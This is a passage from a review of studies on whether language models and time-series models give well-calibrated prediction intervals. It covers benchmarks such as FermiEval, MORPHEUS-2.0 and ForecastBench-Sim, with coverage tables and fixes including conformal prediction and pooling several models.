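Part of this pattern comes from sorting by the outcome. The group with the largest outcomes will include many questions where the outcome was unexpectedly large, just as a good weather forecast looks worse when judged only on extreme days. Sorting by the model's estimate would avoid this problem. Small whole numbers are also easier to cover, since a range of 2 to 5 includes four possible answers.

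More reasoning helped some models. The table shows coverage when the models had background information but no search tool.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | not available |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

Opus 4.5 gained 7 points and its interval score improved, but GPT-5.1 gained nothing from high effort. The search tool helped the weaker open-weight models most, but GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had lower coverage with it (74.6% and 68.0%) than at any effort level without it. These two models may have narrowed their intervals too much after finding more information.

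Coverage also depended on whether the prompt named a confidence level. When it asked for an interval without naming one, GPT-5.4's intervals covered 68% of outcomes and Opus 4.6's covered 67%. Asking for a 90% interval raised coverage to 75% and 74%. The lower figures aren't evidence of overconfidence, because the prompt hadn't specified what probability the interval should have. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is about 65% wider than a 68% interval, but the models widened theirs by only about 15%, assuming the centres stayed the same and errors were normal.

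Three models also gave 80% and 95% intervals. At every level, all three models' intervals contained the true value less often than the requested confidence implied, and the gap grew as that confidence rose.

### Estimating facts

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that models' intervals depended even less on the requested confidence. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses estimation questions from a student science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Models answer with a range whose ends are whole powers of ten. The main tests used three small commercial models on 500 questions, and on average their 99% intervals contained the right answer about 65% of the time.

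Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if it had access to only part of its own distribution. In their theory, each answer draws on a randomly placed slice that holds a share β of the total probability, and the model gives a correct interval for that slice. An interval with a stated probability of 1 − α therefore covers only β(1 − α) of the whole distribution, so coverage can never exceed β, whatever probability the prompt specifies.

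The table compares GPT-4o-mini's results with this formula for β = 65%. The last column uses a different method, which builds the interval from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible first token of its answer.

| Stated probability | Coverage of the model's intervals | Coverage predicted by the theory | Coverage using token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
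| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

The theory roughly fits, but so does a simpler explanation: the model gives much the same range whatever percentage it is asked for, as the software developers did when estimating how long tasks would take. With 500 questions, each coverage figure has a standard error of about 2 points, too large to tell the two explanations apart.

The token probabilities suggest that the model's internal distribution is wider than the intervals it writes. However, intervals built from those probabilities scored worse than the written ones at 90% (an interval score of 33.3 against 27.9) and better only at 95% and 99%. Some of their extra coverage evidently came from being wider than necessary.

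If the theory is right, a simple remedy is to ask the model the same question many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. The slices fall in different places, so together the answers reach into both tails. Epstein and colleagues prove that the result converges to the 90% interval of the model's whole distribution as the number of answers grows, but they report no test of the method. Even if it works, the interval will be calibrated only if the whole distribution is.

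Conformal prediction, which used 500 other questions to calculate how far to extend both ends of every interval, brought coverage close to the target at each level. The three models' average interval score improved from 29.3 to 21.9 for 90% intervals and from 293 to 119 for 99% intervals. But the correction widens every interval by the same number of powers of ten, even on questions the model can answer easily.

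As with trivia questions, all the uncertainty about these facts comes from ignorance, so a model that knew enough could justifiably give a very narrow range. A forecast usually has to allow for chance as well. Intervals for facts are also easier to correct because the answers are available at once, while a forecaster has to wait for outcomes, and next year's questions may not resemble last year's.

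FermiEval tested smaller and older models than most of those in *QuantSightBench*, so its low coverage doesn't show that models are worse at facts than at forecasts. The competition's answers are also rough estimates, and an error in the answer key counts as a miss for the model.

### Models trained on numerical series

Some AI models forecast directly from past numbers and don't use language. In *MORPHEUS-2.0*, Aakriti, Cherukumalli and colleagues (2026) tested one on 97 tasks from areas such as energy, transport and sales. They compared a single model with a pool of five similar ones.

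| | Coverage of 60% intervals | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 34.3% | 49.3% |
| Five models pooled | 53.1% | 75.7% |

If errors are normal and unbiased, both of the single model's figures imply a standard deviation about half what it should be. The narrow intervals also hurt its scores. Its point forecasts were more accurate than those of Chronos-2, a rival model, but its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution, was worse.

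Aakriti and colleagues conclude that the forecasts were too narrow rather than off-centre, because too many outcomes fell below the low percentiles and above the high ones. Their figures imply that between 24% and 27% of outcomes fell on each side of the 80% intervals, when 10% should have. This rules out a large bias in one direction across all the tasks, but the centres could still have been too high on some tasks and too low on others.

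In this case, disagreement among the forecasts widened the pool, which helped make up for individual spreads that were too small. The pool's point forecasts were also about 6% more accurate, but that is far too little to explain the rise in coverage. With normally distributed errors, that rise would require intervals about 1.7 times as wide.

The pooled intervals were slightly worse at long range, where they contained 73.8% of outcomes, compared with 76.9% at short range. To forecast beyond a certain distance, the model adds its own median forecasts to the data and treats them as real observations, which leaves out the uncertainty in those forecasts.

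*TEMPER* (2026) reports similar results for another time-series model, though in a very small test. The model's 90% intervals covered 13 of 24 outcomes. A conformal correction raised this to 20 but produced the widest intervals of the corrections compared.

### Models of late 2026

*QuantSightBench* and FermiEval tested language models that newer systems, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, have since replaced. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage generally improved from one generation to the next, so their figures probably understate the coverage of current models. Later studies still find intervals that are too narrow, but they used different tasks, so they can't show how much coverage has changed.

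*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models, including Astra and Fable 5.1, artificial datasets and asked them to estimate the size of causal effects. Every model's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In about three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow.

An interval calculated using one method of analysis leaves out the uncertainty about which method to use. In one dataset, the true effect was 0.42, but reasonable methods gave answers from 0.11 to 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three separate attempts, because it made a new choice of method each time.

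In forecasts of simulated worlds, the forecast's centre was a much bigger problem. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a report on a strategy game in progress. They then replayed the rest of each game 1,000 times and compared each forecast with the distribution of outcomes. The 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the outcomes, depending on the model.

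Lee and colleagues' other results suggest that the forecasts' centre was at fault, though they note that it could have been the width. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. In a separate test on historical American measles data, the figure was 82% for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. The models greatly underestimated growth, so widening their intervals equally in both directions would correct them poorly.

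The models had less information than the simulator, because each replay started from the exact state of the game, which the report only summarised. Having less information could justify wider forecasts but not low coverage, as the climatological forecaster showed. A fairer objection is that Lee and colleagues used the lowest available reasoning setting where they could, and more reasoning had improved some models' coverage in *QuantSightBench*.

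In another of their simulations, the models predicted how many people would catch a disease. Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with a forecast from standard epidemic equations, which used only numbers from the models' prompt. This forecast was a single number with a standard deviation of zero, yet it had a better CRPS than 17 of the 24 models. It was always within 12% of the true median, and the CRPS penalizes a standard deviation of zero only mildly.

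None of these studies gave people and models the same questions, so they can't show which group is more overconfident. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a study by Don Moore that did. People and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, then estimated how accurate their guesses were. The platform invited researchers to submit predictions of the results by 30 November 2026.
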